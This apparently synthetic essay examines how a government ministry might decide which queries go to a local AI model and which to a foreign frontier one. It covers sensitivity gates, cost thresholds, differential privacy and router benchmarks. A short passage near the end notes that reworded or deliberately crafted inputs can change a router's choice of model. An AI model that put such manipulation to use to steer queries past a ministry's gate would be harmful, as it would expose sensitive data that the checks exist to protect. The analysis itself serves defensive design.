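# Deciding which government queries go to a foreign AI model

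## Why a government would use two models, and what it must decide

Many governments run AI language models on machines they control and also pay for stronger ones that foreign companies own and host. A person or a program then has to choose which model handles each query. That choice affects what foreigners can learn about the government's business, what sort of answers its officials read, and whether anyone can later explain a government decision to the person it hurt.

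A health ministry in a country with no leading AI company of its own might use AI for four jobs. Its staff translate public leaflets, such as those on vaccination, into minority languages. They summarise patients' complaints, which are letters full of names, dates and diagnoses. They plan how to share out scarce medical supplies, such as a shipment of antiviral drugs too small for all the hospitals that want some. They also draft decisions on benefit claims, which an official signs and an applicant can appeal. A modest model on the ministry's own server may translate a leaflet well but plan the supplies badly, and the supply plan is the job where a foreign company's help is most awkward to accept.

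### Local, open-weight and foreign frontier models

A local model is one that runs on machines the government controls, whoever made it. A foreign frontier model is one of the most capable models, owned by a company subject to another state's law, and the government reaches it over a network. It stays foreign even if the company runs it in a data centre inside the country. Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, make the same distinction for data, noting that a law can keep data on servers inside the country without stopping a foreign firm from accessing and managing it there.

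Open-weight models make the local option affordable. Their developers publish the trained parameters, or weights, for others to download and run. In *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), the Washington think tank CNAS counted 184 government-backed AI projects in 67 countries by mid-2026. Most of the national-model projects that disclosed their starting point began with a foreign open-weight model, which the government's engineers trained further on their own material. Three-fifths of those foreign models were American. The ministry's local model may therefore well come from California or Hangzhou. Running it locally keeps the queries in the country but doesn't remove whatever its developers trained into it.

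The strongest models come from a few firms in the United States and China, mostly because training costs so much. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) puts the two countries' share of the computing power behind frontier AI at about 90%, and all fifty of the top-ranked general-purpose models come from them. The hardware and energy cost of a leading model's final training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and at that rate a single large run would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs three to five billion dollars and draws as much as 180 megawatts. The two countries also lead the looser count of "notable" models in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, with 50 American and 30 Chinese releases in 2025. South Korea had five, and a few other places had one each. Companies made over 90% of the notable models.

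Running a finished model is a much smaller undertaking. Woodward and Rogoyski roughly estimate that a state that wants its own machines for sensitive work would spend tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars.

How much does the ministry give up by staying local? Epoch AI, a research group that merges many benchmarks into one index, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones (whose owners keep the weights private) by four months on average since January. The lag depends on the task. In October the group put it at six to seven months for cybersecurity, according to the running list in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Counting in months can also hide a large difference on the hardest work. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a joint British and American government test of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model from July 2026, on 41 software flaws. Kimi K3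 achieved the most severe kind of break-in on none of them, while the most capable closed models averaged twenty. (The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have seen less.)

The ministry may not be able to run the best open-weight model anyway. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. By CNAS's count, about two-thirds of the national models that governments have trained from scratch have fewer than 70 billion. The relevant gap for the ministry is between the frontier and the best model its own servers can run. That gap matters little for some jobs. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, a Swiss model well below the frontier, to translate confidential documents, and the adapted model translates them better than Llama Scout, an open-weight model from the American company Meta.

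A ministry with both kinds of work has a clear reason to keep two models. Another reason is that it could lose access to the foreign one. In June 2026, customers of the American company Anthropic lost access to its two most advanced models after an export order from the US government.

### The query, the data and the authority to decide

When the ministry uses the foreign model, it can handle three things separately: the query, the data and the authority to decide. The query is the instruction. The data is everything sent with it, which may include a letter, a spreadsheet, the earlier conversation and records that the software retrieves automatically. The authority to decide is the power to settle the matter, and it gradually shifts to the model whenever officials adopt its answers without a real check.

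| Task | Query | Data attached | What the answer may settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating a leaflet | "Put this into plain Tamil" | Text meant for the public | Wording, which staff can correct |
| Summarising a complaint | "Give the main points in five lines" | Name, clinic, diagnosis | Which complaints get a closer reading |
| Sharing out supplies | "Propose a split among these hospitals" | Stocks and patient numbers, perhaps already public | Which hospital goes short |
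| Drafting a benefit decision | "Draft a decision under these rules" | Income, medical history | A person's legal entitlement |

Asking for a five-line summary of the complaint letter is harmless, but the letter contains a patient's diagnosis, so the data is sensitive. The supply plan can be the opposite case. If the ministry has already published every stock level and patient count, sending them to a foreign model leaks nothing. The task is still sensitive, because the minister would be letting a foreign company propose who goes without supplies, and would have to defend that split in parliament.

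Withholding data is also harder than it looks. *Sovereign 2.0*, a 2026 paper on government cloud systems, points out that a service hosted at home may still pass prompts, logs and embeddings (lists of numbers that encode a text's meaning) to outside processors. The ministry can try to separate the data that identifies people from the data the model needs for its reasoning. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026) formally divides each record into identifying content and structure, and only a version without the identifying content goes to the foreign model. For the supply plan, this would mean replacing hospital names with codes and leaving the quantities unchanged.

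Such stripping hides the sensitive values in a query (names, numbers, places and identifiers). It does less to hide task intent, which is what the asker is trying to do. For example, a reader could still recognise a coded table of hospitals with too few antivirals as a plan for a shortage.

As for authority, the company that built a model has one strong claim to be heard, since it knows the model's weaknesses better than any customer. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (2026) accepts this but argues that the company is badly placed to judge whether a particular action is acceptable in context. The paper is about businesses, but its argument applies easily to governments. Although OpenAI may know how often its model misreads a table, it doesn't know which hospital has the only dialysis ward in the province.

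### The two parts of a router

A router decides which model receives a query, and it has two parts. The sensitivity gate decides whether the query may leave government control. The capability router then picks the model suited to the query from those still permitted.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *vLLM Semantic Router*, describe such a program. It first extracts signals from each request. Keyword matches and the user's permissions take under a millisecond, and small neural classifiers, including one that looks for personal data, take 10 to 120 milliseconds. Administrators write rules that combine the signals with AND, OR and NOT. Each rule has its own list of candidate models, so a privacy rule can list only on-premise models. A selection algorithm then searches that list for the best value. In the healthcare set-up they sketch, sensitive queries go only to on-premise models, and the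 software removes personal details and doesn't store answers for reuse.

The gate has to come before the router compares models. Researchers designed most routers to save money, and Vinjam and Narukulla (2026) complain in *Separating Intelligence from Inference* that two of the best known, FrugalGPT and RouteLLM, weigh quality against cost and leave out data sovereignty. Adding sensitivity as another factor would not be enough, because a large enough gain in quality could outweigh it and send a patient's file abroad. If the gate has already ruled out the foreign model, the router cannot choose it, however much better its answer would be.

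It also has to stay in force after the first choice of model. Moslem and Kelleher (2026), in *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*, distinguish routing, which picks a model once, from cascading, in which a small model tries first and the system turns to a larger one if the answer looks poor. In a cascade, a complaint that started on the local model can go abroad because the local summary was bad. The fallback, the system's response when the chosen model is unavailable or fails, can also send the complaint abroad if the ministry's server breaks down.

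A ministry can route queries in three ways. The official can choose between two windows open on her screen. She knows the context better than any software, but on a busy afternoon she may paste a letter into the wrong window. The ministry can instead set a written rule, such as that patient files never leave the building. Compliance is easy to check afterwards, but the rule also holds back harmless files and misses revealing questions with no file attached. Or a program can read every query and decide where to send it, though it will misjudge some. These methods are easy to combine, for example with a written rule as the gate and a program as the capability router.

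Commercial products already contain routers. *RouterArena* (2025) gives GPT-5, which OpenAI released with a built-in router, as the leading example. The ministry can't use that kind of router to keep sensitive queries in the country, because a query is already abroad when the router reads it.

### Three risks and three policies

The ministry risks leakage, meaning that information reaches people abroad who should not have it. If staff ask a foreign model to translate a cholera leaflet into the languages of one border district before any public announcement, anyone who reads that query can guess where the ministry expects cholera. Many queries that reveal nothing individually can reveal a good deal together, which is called accumulated leakage. The router's choices can also give information away. *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata* (2026) observes that a routing decision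 that depends on a query's sensitivity is itself a sign of how sensitive the query is.

A value conflict arises when a model's answers reflect the priorities of another country or a company. Taiwan's government had this in mind with TAIDE, a model built on Meta's Llama partly to counter Chinese chatbots. Chinese law requires those chatbots to uphold "core socialist" values, according to Lawfare. A local model can have the same problem if its weights came from abroad.

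An accountability gap arises when nobody can answer for a decision. For example, an applicant may appeal against a refused benefit, and the official who signed the letter may be unable to say which model drafted it or why the model recommended refusal. A routing record partly closes this gap by logging what an official asked, which model answered and under which rule, and who used the answer.

Governments can respond to these risks with one of three broad policies. One is to keep everything local. Bayes Impact, which builds such systems for public services, argues that a public body then doesn't depend on a supplier who can change the price or withdraw the service, and that its own staff can inspect the code.

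Another sends everything to the strongest model under contract. The ministry gets the best answers available and relies on the terms it has negotiated, including those on abuse monitoring and zero data retention. In abuse monitoring, the provider scans and sometimes stores queries and answers to detect misuse. Under zero data retention, the provider promises not to store queries or answers after replying.

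The remaining policy divides the work between the two models, and it is the only one that needs a router in the full sense. According to *PRISM* (2025), a common form of this policy sends private prompts to a small local model and the rest to the cloud. The paper's example of a prompt that is safe to send to the cloud is a question about the capital of France, but few of the ministry's queries are that harmless.

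### What kinds of evidence exist

The evidence on these choices includes theory, such as Singh and Sengupta's model of a government that opens itself to foreign technology until the added exposure outweighs the added benefit. It also includes laboratory experiments on routers, comparisons of how models answer the same question, accounts of systems in use, legal texts, and records of incidents. Almost none of it tests a complete government router on real queries, including the gate, the capability router, the fallback and the official who acts on the answer.

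The closest evidence comes from router experiments, which mostly measure quality and cost. RouterBench, a widely used test collection, holds more than 405,000 stored answers from eleven models to general tasks such as exam questions, mathematics and programming. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) draws on 21 general datasets and leaves out specialised fields such as health administration. *When the Cheapest Feasible Router Fails* (2026), a November audit of routers, also uses stored benchmark results rather than live traffic, where topics shift and providers change their models and terms. Moslem and Kelleher surveyed the field and judged that evaluation "still lacks maturity", though they list one benchmark, DSC, that extends to privacy and safety.

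Studies of real public services have the opposite limitation. *Governed Sovereign RAG for Public Administration* (2026) examines all 380 interactions logged on a citizens' portal in the Mexican state of Tlaxcala between mid-February and mid-April 2026. The queries were real, but the language models, with three and four billion parameters, ran on-site, so the study can't show how well a router chooses between domestic and foreign models. To test that, auditors would need to insert fake sensitive queries and check whether the router sends them abroad. They would also need a routing record complete enough to follow each one to the official who used the answer.

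## A rule for choosing the model, worked through with numbers

Suppose an official at the health ministry has a query that either model could answer. The foreign model is more likely to get it right, but the query may contain information that shouldn't go abroad. The simplest rule is to send the query to the foreign model if the expected gain in answer quality exceeds the expected loss from a leak. "Expected" here means averaged over many similar queries. The euro amounts and error rates in this section are illustrative unless a named source supplies them.

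### Expected gain against expected loss

Let *f* be the share of such queries that the foreign model gets right, *h* the share that the local model gets right, and *v* the value of a right answer. Let *p* be the probability that the query is sensitive, and *C* the loss if it leaks. A local answer is then worth *h* × *v* on average. A foreign answer is worth *f* × *v*, minus the expected loss of *p* × *C*. Sending the query abroad is the better choice if

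(*f* − *h*) × *v* > *p* × *C*

Suppose the foreign model is right 90% of the time, the local one 75%, and a right answer saves the ministry 20 euros of staff time. Using the foreign model then gains an average of 0.15 × 20 = 3 euros per query. If a leak costs 10,000 euros, the official should send the query only if the probability that it is sensitive is below 3 / 10,000, or 0.03%.

This rule treats every sensitive query that goes abroad as a leak. A provider that deletes everything would do less damage, and the ministry could lower *C* if it had evidence of the deletion. The ministry also has to estimate *p* for everything sent with the query, including the earlier conversation. *Privacy Guard & Token Parsimony by Prompt and Context Handling and LLM Routing* (2026) therefore models the chance of a leak as proportional to the sensitive information in the full text.

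The rule is old. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gave the general version, which is that software that sorts things into classes should pick the class with the lowest expected loss. Doctors use a similar rule. *The threshold model revisited* describes how Pauker and Kassirer worked out the probability of disease at which treating a patient and not treating her have equal expected value. Above that probability, the doctor treats. Among AI routers, *Meta-Router* (2025) uses the same inequality, but weighs money instead of the harm from a leak. It picks an expensive model over a cheap one only if the gain in quality exceeds the weighted extra cost.

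As *To do or not to do* (2021) points out, a threshold based on costs works only if the software's estimates are calibrated, meaning that about 1% of the queries it rates at 1% turn out to be sensitive. Scores that only rank queries by risk are not enough. Calibration is very hard to check at 0.03%, where a calibrated estimate implies about three sensitive queries in 10,000. If the ministry found six, it couldn't easily tell whether the estimates were wrong or the difference was due to chance.

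### Ten thousand queries a day

In practice, a sensitivity gate often labels each query as either sensitive or harmless, and some of its labels are wrong. Suppose the ministry's staff make 10,000 queries a day, of which 5%, or 500, are sensitive. The gate misses 2% of the sensitive queries and holds back 4% of the 9,500 harmless ones. It therefore sends 10 sensitive queries abroad every day and keeps 380 harmless ones at home.

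With these prices, the ministry would do better without the foreign model, even though the gate catches 98% of sensitive queries. The gate lets 9,130 queries through each day. At 3 euros each, the better answers are worth 27,390 euros, while the ten leaks cost 100,000 euros. The threshold test leads to the same conclusion, because 10 of the 9,130 queries that pass the gate are sensitive. That is 0.11%, nearly four times the limit of 0.03%.

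Holding back a harmless query (a false alarm) costs 3 euros. Letting a sensitive one through (a miss) costs 9,997 euros, which is 10,000 euros for the leak minus the 3 euros gained from a better answer. The ministry should therefore accept more than 3,300 extra false alarms to prevent one miss. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) gives the threshold as the cost of a false alarm divided by the combined cost of a false alarm and a miss. Here that is 3 / (3 + 9,997), which is again 0.03%.

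| Policy | Sensitive queries sent abroad per day | Harmless queries kept at home per day | Daily gain or loss against keeping everything local (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything local | 0 | 9,500 | 0 |
| Everything abroad | 500 | 0 | −4,970,000 |
| The gate above | 10 | 380 | −72,610 |
| A stricter gate, which misses 0.4% and wrongly holds back 20% | 2 | 1,900 | +2,806 |
| A ban on one source, then the original gate | 2 | 860 | +5,926 |

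The last row assumes that the ministry's case-file system produces 400 of the 500 sensitive queries, along with 500 harmless ones. A written rule keeps all 900 from the foreign model, so the gate checks only the other 9,100. Only 100 of those are sensitive, and the gate misses two of them. This policy does better than the stricter gate and holds back fewer than half as many harmless queries.

The advantage could easily disappear, though, because sensitive queries from outside the case-file system may be harder to recognise. They lack obvious signs such as a patient number. If the gate missed three of them a day instead of two, the ministry would lose money again.

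### When a price turns into a ban

The ministry can send a query abroad if doing so is worth more than the expected cost of a leak, *p* × *C*. This rule works better for small harms than for large ones. If a leak costs 30 euros, for example because a routine press release comes out a day early, the ministry can send any query with less than a 10% chance of being sensitive, and a gate can be accurate enough to apply that limit. If a leak costs a million euros, the limit is three in a million. The ministry cannot show that any gate is accurate enough to clear a query at that limit, so it would refuse every query that might contain such material.

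The government may as well ban these queries by source or label, for example by never sending the foreign model anything from the patient database or any document marked secret. Such a ban is cheap to run. Prices suit small harms, where an occasional mistake is tolerable.

Giving privacy more weight can move a rule closer to a ban on sending data. *Auditing and Mitigating Privacy Leakage in Cloud-Edge Collaborative Decoding* (2026) describes a working system in which a small local model and a larger cloud model choose each word of an answer together. At each step, the software weighs privacy against usefulness to decide which of the small model's word probabilities to upload. When the researchers raised the weight on privacy, the software uploaded nothing in a larger share of steps. The extra privacy reduced usefulness only a little, because in most steps the software could hold back many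 of the probabilities without changing the top choice of word.

Singh and Sengupta's model of a country's openness to foreign technology has the same property. In it, the first step towards openness brings the largest benefit, while every step adds the same exposure. So if the exposure from the first step outweighs its benefit, the best amount of openness is zero.

Weitzman showed in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) that controlling something with a price is equivalent to fixing its quantity if the planner knows all the costs and benefits. If the planner is unsure, a price leaves the quantity uncertain, and a fixed quantity may turn out needlessly expensive. In *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (2019), Weitzman restated the rule that a price is better if the slope of the marginal benefit is less than the slope of the marginal cost, and a quantity is better if it is greater.

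The ministry gains secrecy by giving up some of the foreign model's answers. If each further leak does about as much harm as the last, a few more or fewer leaks than planned hardly matter, so a price works well. If the harm jumps at some point, the ministry needs to control the number of leaks directly. Weitzman's example is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. The government should order the planes, because too few might come if it named a price and waited for offers. A patient file with the address of a women's refuge is similar, except that no leak is tolerable.

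Weitzman also noticed that a quantity rule can be much easier to enforce. Measuring how much pollution seeps out of an open-pit mine is nearly impossible, but an inspector can see whether the mine has installed the required equipment. Similarly, the ministry can't measure a probability of 0.03%, but it can easily see whether a text came from the patient database.

The legal economists Kaplow and Shavell object that the case for quantities assumes a single fixed price, and that a price that rises with the harm works better than a fixed quantity. A router could apply such a price by setting a different threshold for every query, charging 30 euros for a press release and a million for the refuge's address. But the ministry would need to know both the harm and its probability for each query. Where it knows them roughly, as with minor harms, Kaplow and Shavell have the better argument. For grave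 harms the ministry usually doesn't know them, and the right price would be high enough to act as a ban anyway.

*Prices vs Quantities under Severe Uncertainty* (Hill, 2024) gives some support to fixed limits where nobody can justify particular probabilities. Hill compares carbon taxes with emissions permits, judging each policy by its worst expected result across all the probabilities that the evidence allows. If the evidence only narrows down the possible costs, without making some more likely than others, the best permit policy is always at least as good as the best tax. This result depends on ignorance about the cost of cutting emissions. The equivalent for the ministry is not knowing how much it loses by keeping queries at home, rather than not knowing how bad a leak would be, though ministries may well be ignorant of both.

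### Wasted capability and losses without a price

Singh and Sengupta warn that banning foreign cloud providers can damage innovation and competitiveness, especially in smaller economies. Scale's *The Cost of Control* (2026) similarly argues that strict procurement rules may cut officials off from the best tools. Scale builds AI systems for governments, so it has a commercial interest in this argument, but the arithmetic supports it. In the 10,000-query example, the 380 harmless queries that stay at home get 57 more wrong answers a day than the foreign model would have given, and one of those might be a mistranslated dose.

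The ministry can reduce the waste by keeping its bans narrow and improving the local model. If the local model's accuracy rose from 75% to 85%, those 380 queries would get only 19 extra wrong answers. The gain from using the foreign model would also fall to one euro per query, so the ministry would have less reason to take the risk. Improving the local model is a good solution for translation and summaries, but a weaker one for the hardest planning tasks, where a government may be unable to afford to close the gap.

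Another complaint is that some losses, such as the exposure of a patient's HIV diagnosis, have no price. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* points out that the losses in such rules can be medical or psychological as well as financial, as long as they are comparable. Someone still has to say how much worse one loss is than another.

A more practical reply is that a ministry that runs a gate has already put a price on a leak, even if nobody wrote it down. The gate in the example breaks even at a cost of 2,739 euros per leak, so any ministry that knowingly uses it for those 3-euro gains is acting as if a patient's exposure costs less than that. Once the figure is written down, a patients' group can challenge it.

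I think this reply refutes the claim that pricing is impossible, but it doesn't show that pricing is fair. The ministry gets the better answers, while the patient suffers the leak. Adding the two together assumes that about 3,300 slightly better answers can make up for one exposed patient. A government can reject that assumption, which gives it a reason for a ban whatever the size of *C*. Scale's paper comes close to this view when it says that "hard safety and security goals are not fungible", meaning that a government can't trade them for savings elsewhere.

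### How small disclosures add up

So far the ministry has judged each query separately, which ignores leakage that builds up across queries. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) gives an example. An employer that pays for its staff's healthcare may see how many employees are in treatment for cancer. The count includes no names, but if it goes up on the day a new employee starts, the employer can guess her diagnosis.

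Differential privacy is a mathematical way to limit such guesses and to add up the risk from many disclosures. It applies when someone adds random noise to data before releasing it. Imagine two datasets that are identical except that one includes a particular patient's record. If the released result would look much the same either way, nobody can learn much about that patient from it. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, define this precisely. For every such pair of datasets D and D′, and every set S of possible results, a noisy release M must satisfy

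Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Epsilon (ε) measures how much the patient's record can change the odds, so a smaller epsilon means more privacy. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for rare failures. If epsilon is 0.1 and delta is zero, the patient's record can make any result at most 10.5% more likely, since e^0.1 is about 1.105. An attacker who accepts a 5% rate of false alarms will detect the patient at most 5.5% of the time.

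Now suppose the ministry makes 1,000 releases about the same patients, each with independent noise and an epsilon of 0.1. The probability ratios multiply, so the epsilons add up to 100. This is basic composition. It covers the worst case, in which every release happens to point the same way. That is extremely unlikely with random noise, so the ministry can get a lower total by accepting a small delta. Kairouz and colleagues give the standard formula for this, known as advanced composition, where *k* is the number of releases:

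total ε = *k*ε(e^ε − 1) + ε√(2*k* ln(1/δ))

With 1,000 releases and a delta of one in a million, the two parts are 10.5 and 16.6, so the total is about 27. Steinke's version of the theorem gives about 22. The comparisons in *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy* (2015) put advanced composition 30% to 40% above the exact optimum, which suggests a true figure of about 20.

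An epsilon of 27 sounds far better than one of 100, but for the patient there is little difference. The privacy consultant who blogs as Ted, in *What's up with all these large privacy budgets?*, explains epsilon by how far it lets an attacker's suspicion grow. Someone who starts out 10% sure of a fact about a patient could become more than 99% sure at an epsilon of 7. The same calculation for the ministry's releases gives these limits:

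| Releases at ε = 0.1 | Total by basic composition | Total by advanced composition | Highest level a 10% suspicion could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 11% |
| 10 | 1 | 1.8 | 23% |
| 100 | 10 | 6.3 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 27 | Almost 100% |

(The last column uses the lower total in each row and ignores delta.)

These are upper limits, and a high one doesn't prove that anyone has learned anything. Ted notes that real attacks often achieve much less than the limits allow, for reasons that researchers don't fully understand. The totals apply only to releases about the same person or thing, so a thousand releases about a thousand different patients don't add up like this for any of them. In Ted's invented hospital dataset, epsilon is 21 for a person with several visits but only 7 for each visit.

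*Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-turn LLM Agents* (Anshumaan, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) measures how quickly repeated releases help an attacker. The experiment used medical values from a large American health survey and a variant of differential privacy that gives weaker protection against distinguishing values that are further apart. At an epsilon of 0.1 per release, the attacker's average error fell from 21.8% after one query to 6.2% after sixteen. Adding noise once and reusing the same noisy value stopped the decline, but this requires software that finds every sensitive value, which the paper assumes is available.

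The ministry's ordinary queries are less protected than any of these examples. If an official pastes in a letter unchanged, there is no noise and no finite epsilon. Even perfect differential privacy would leave some government secrets exposed. Near, Darais and colleagues explain in slides on the US standards agency's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* that a private analysis should still reveal useful information about the population, which may be what the government needs to keep secret. For example, a foreign company could learn that a border district has cholera without identifying any patient.

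The ministry therefore has to compare the gain from each query with what the query reveals when combined with everything already sent. Suppose 1,000 queries about antiviral stocks each bring a gain of 3 euros, and together they reveal a shortage that the government would pay 10,000 euros to hide. Each query passes the rule on its own, yet the ministry ends up 7,000 euros worse off. It needs a quantity limit on what it sends about any one subject, even where each query's own price is small.

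The router needs a running total to enforce a cap. *AVEC* (2025), a design for privacy-preserving local AI agents, sets a privacy budget for each query and draws on earlier work on "odometers" that track the total loss. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026) surveys privacy in AI agents and treats budgeting over a whole session as an open problem. A government would have to budget over months and across many officials.

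### Wrong answers, interruptions and foreign values

The simple rule values a wrong answer at zero, but a wrong answer may do harm. If *w* is the cost of acting on one, the gain from using the foreign model becomes (*f* − *h*) × (*v* + *w*). Suppose a mistake in the supply plan costs 2,000 euros because a hospital has to buy antivirals in an emergency. The gain then rises from 3 euros per query to 303, and the limit on *p* rises from 0.03% to about 3%. The case for sending a query abroad is therefore strongest when mistakes are expensive and the data is already public.

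The foreign service may also stop, as it did for some of Anthropic's customers in June 2026. If there is a 0.1% chance that the service is down when an official needs it, and each stranded query costs 500 euros, the ministry should subtract half a euro from the gain. A good fallback reduces this cost. Scale's paper uses different tiers for a cutoff that leaves hospital patients untreated and one that only forces a change of supplier, and an average per query does not show that difference. The ministry should count only the extra risk from going abroad, because local machines fail too. In 2021, for example, a fire destroyed an important data centre of the French cloud company OVHcloud.

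Value conflict needs the same treatment. Suppose 1% of the foreign model's answers have a slant that the official doesn't notice, at a cost of 100 euros each. That takes another euro off the gain. A local model with foreign weights may have a slant of its own, so again only the difference counts, and it could favour the foreign model. The fuller rule is to send the query if

(*f* − *h*) × (*v* + *w*) − *s* − *b* > *p* × *C*

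where *s* is the extra expected cost of interruptions and *b* the extra expected cost of value conflicts. With *w* at 20 euros, the left side is 6 − 0.5 − 1, or 4.5 euros, and the limit on *p* is 0.045%.

The figure for *b* is the least trustworthy of these. Unlike random mistakes, a slant pushes many answers in the same direction. If a model plays down criticism of doctors in every complaint it summarises, each summary may be only slightly off while the ministry's overall picture of its hospitals is badly wrong. Accountability doesn't fit into the inequality, however large the foreign model's advantage.

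Even the accuracy figures are harder to get than the example suggests, because the router has to estimate the gap between the two models for each query before either model answers. On a simple leaflet, both may be right 95% of the time, so sending it abroad gains nothing. On the supply plan, the gap may be far wider than 15 points.

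## Experiments on software that chooses between models

Since at least 2023, researchers have built programs called capability routers, which estimate the difference in ability between two models on a query before either one answers it. A ministry could use these programs to send fewer queries abroad.

### How a router learns to choose

In *RouteLLM*, Ong, Almahairi and colleagues (2024) trained a router to choose between a strong model and a weak one. They started with about 65,000 comparisons among 64 models from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask a question and vote for the better of two unnamed models' answers. Most pairs of models had rarely been compared, so the researchers sorted the models into ten tiers and treated the top two tiers as strong and the third as weak. They also had GPT-4 judge about 120,000 more pairs of answers, for about $700.

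They then trained a predictor on the questions and the results to estimate the probability that the strong model would give the better answer to a new question. One version gives the most weight to votes on similar past questions, while another is a language model with eight billion parameters. An administrator sets a threshold on this probability. At a threshold of 0.6, questions with an estimated probability of at least 60% go to the strong model, and the rest go to the weak model.

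Moving the threshold produces a cost-quality curve, which shows how good the answers are for each share of questions sent to the strong model. Ong and colleagues measure how much of the gap in quality between the two models the router recovers. In the ministry example, the local model is right 75% of the time and the foreign one 90%, so a router that was right 84% of the time would recover nine of the 15 points, or 60%.

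For the ministry, the share of questions sent to the strong model is also the share that goes abroad. In one of the paper's examples, with GPT-4 as the strong model and the open-weight Mixtral 8x7B as the weak one, the router had to send about 37% of questions to GPT-4 to close half the performance gap between them. Picking questions at random would have required sending 50%. The router helped, but a ministry with the same results would still send over a third of its queries abroad to get half the benefit of the strong model.

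RouteLLM more than halved costs on public tests with little loss of quality. Hybrid LLM, another router from 2024, predicts how difficult a query is. *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (2026) reports that it made up to 40% fewer calls to the large model with no loss of quality. That result depends on which models it chooses between. According to *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026), sending 40% of queries to the smaller model did not reduce quality when both were similar Llama models, but lowered an automatic quality score by 2.9% when the larger one was GPT-3.5. A ministry's two models will usually differ more than two sizes of Llama do.

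### Letting the local model answer first

*FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) describes a cascade of three models that read financial headlines and predicted the price of gold. The cheapest model, GPT-J, answered first, and a small scoring model rated its answer from 0 to 1. If the answer scored above 0.96, the system accepted it. Otherwise the system sent the headline to a second model, whose answer had to score above only 0.37. If that answer also scored too low, the system used GPT-4. The cascade cost 80% less than GPT-4 alone and was 1.5% more accurate, because the cheaper models were right about some headlines that GPT-4 got wrong. The largest saving reported in the paper is 98%.

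A cascade has an advantage for the ministry because its check can use the local model's answer as well as the question, while a router that chooses in advance has only the question. Nothing leaves the building unless the local answer fails the check. But when it fails, the official has to wait for two answers, and the check is useful only if it detects when the local model is wrong.

Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, tested whether a small model's confidence can serve as that check. They gave multiple-choice questions in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu to three pairs of models, and measured confidence as the gap between the probabilities of the small model's top two choices. They compared questions that the larger model would correct with questions where asking it wouldn't help. The small model was less confident about the question that the larger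 model would correct in 71% of comparisons on sorting texts by topic, 61% on reading comprehension and 51% on reasoning. Chance would give 50% on each task. Even on the 20% of reasoning questions they were most confident about, the small models got between 63% and 86% wrong.

The models had at most four billion parameters, so a ministry's larger local model might do better. Still, the ministry would rely on the check most for reasoning tasks, such as the supply plan.

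The experiment also showed that a cascade can treat languages unequally. When the researchers passed on to the larger model the half of the questions that the smaller model was least confident about, the share passed on differed between languages by up to 30 percentage points. If the larger model were abroad, people who wrote in one language would have less privacy than people who wrote in another. Passing on the same share of questions in each language removed this difference with little loss of accuracy.

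### What the benchmarks found

More recent tests compare many routers on the same questions. Two of the largest appear in *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) and *LLMRouter* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2026). The ideal router in the table below picks a model with a right answer whenever one exists. Researchers can work out its choices only after the models have answered.

| Test | Design | Best results | Failures |
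|---|---|---|---|
| *RouterArena* | 12 routers, 8,400 queries in 44 subject categories | Two routers cut costs by about 35% and lost less than 2% of accuracy | Most routers overused their strongest model |
| *LLMRouterBench* | 10 routers, 33 models | Up to 4% more accurate than GPT-5 alone, or 31.7% cheaper at the same accuracy | The commercial OpenRouter, with its own set of models, scored 24.7% below GPT-5 |
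| Lu and colleagues | 21 routers, five benchmarks | The top five routers were 0.22 points apart on average | The best were 10.6 to 29.4 points below the ideal router |
| Feng and colleagues | More than 16 routers, 18 models, 4,767 queries | Trained routers beat the best single model by 14.6% | No router was best on every task |

The gains of 4% and 14.6% come from different models and tasks, so they don't show that routers improved during 2026. A ministry would probably see a smaller gain than either, because these routers could usually pick from a dozen or more models with different strengths, while the ministry has one local model and one foreign one. In *LLMRouterBench*, Hybrid LLM and FrugalGPT struggled to save money without falling below GPT-5's accuracy.

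Lu and colleagues explain that such different designs perform so similarly because the routers mostly learn which models are good overall, and little about which model will be right on a particular query. The routers fail on queries that only a few models can answer. In four of the five benchmarks, those queries made up at most 16% of the total but caused more than half of the shortfall against the ideal router. The researchers then trained eight routers on ten times as much data, with larger text encoders and more thorough training, but accuracy rose by only 1.24 points on average.

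These experiments suggest that a router may need to examine the start of a model's answer. The ministry can do this with its local model without revealing anything, which is another argument for a cascade.

Many routers also sort queries by topic rather than difficulty. In *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2025) tested routers on questions chosen because the weak model could answer them as well as the strong one. Three open-source routers nevertheless sent 94% to 100% of simple translations to the strong model. With such a router, the ministry could send nearly all of its leaflets abroad for no benefit.

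In *RouterArena*, both commercial and academic routers often switched models when the researchers reworded a query or added typing errors. The results of Kassem and colleagues suggest that someone could also deliberately write an input to change a router's choice.

A router can leak a query before choosing a model. In *RouterArena*'s tests, RouteLLM and the vLLM Semantic Router sent queries to OpenAI, which turned them into embeddings that the routers used to choose a model. A ministry that installed either router in this form would expose sensitive queries to OpenAI, as it would with GPT-5's built-in router, unless it first ran its sensitivity gate on its own machines.

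### New models, subjects and languages

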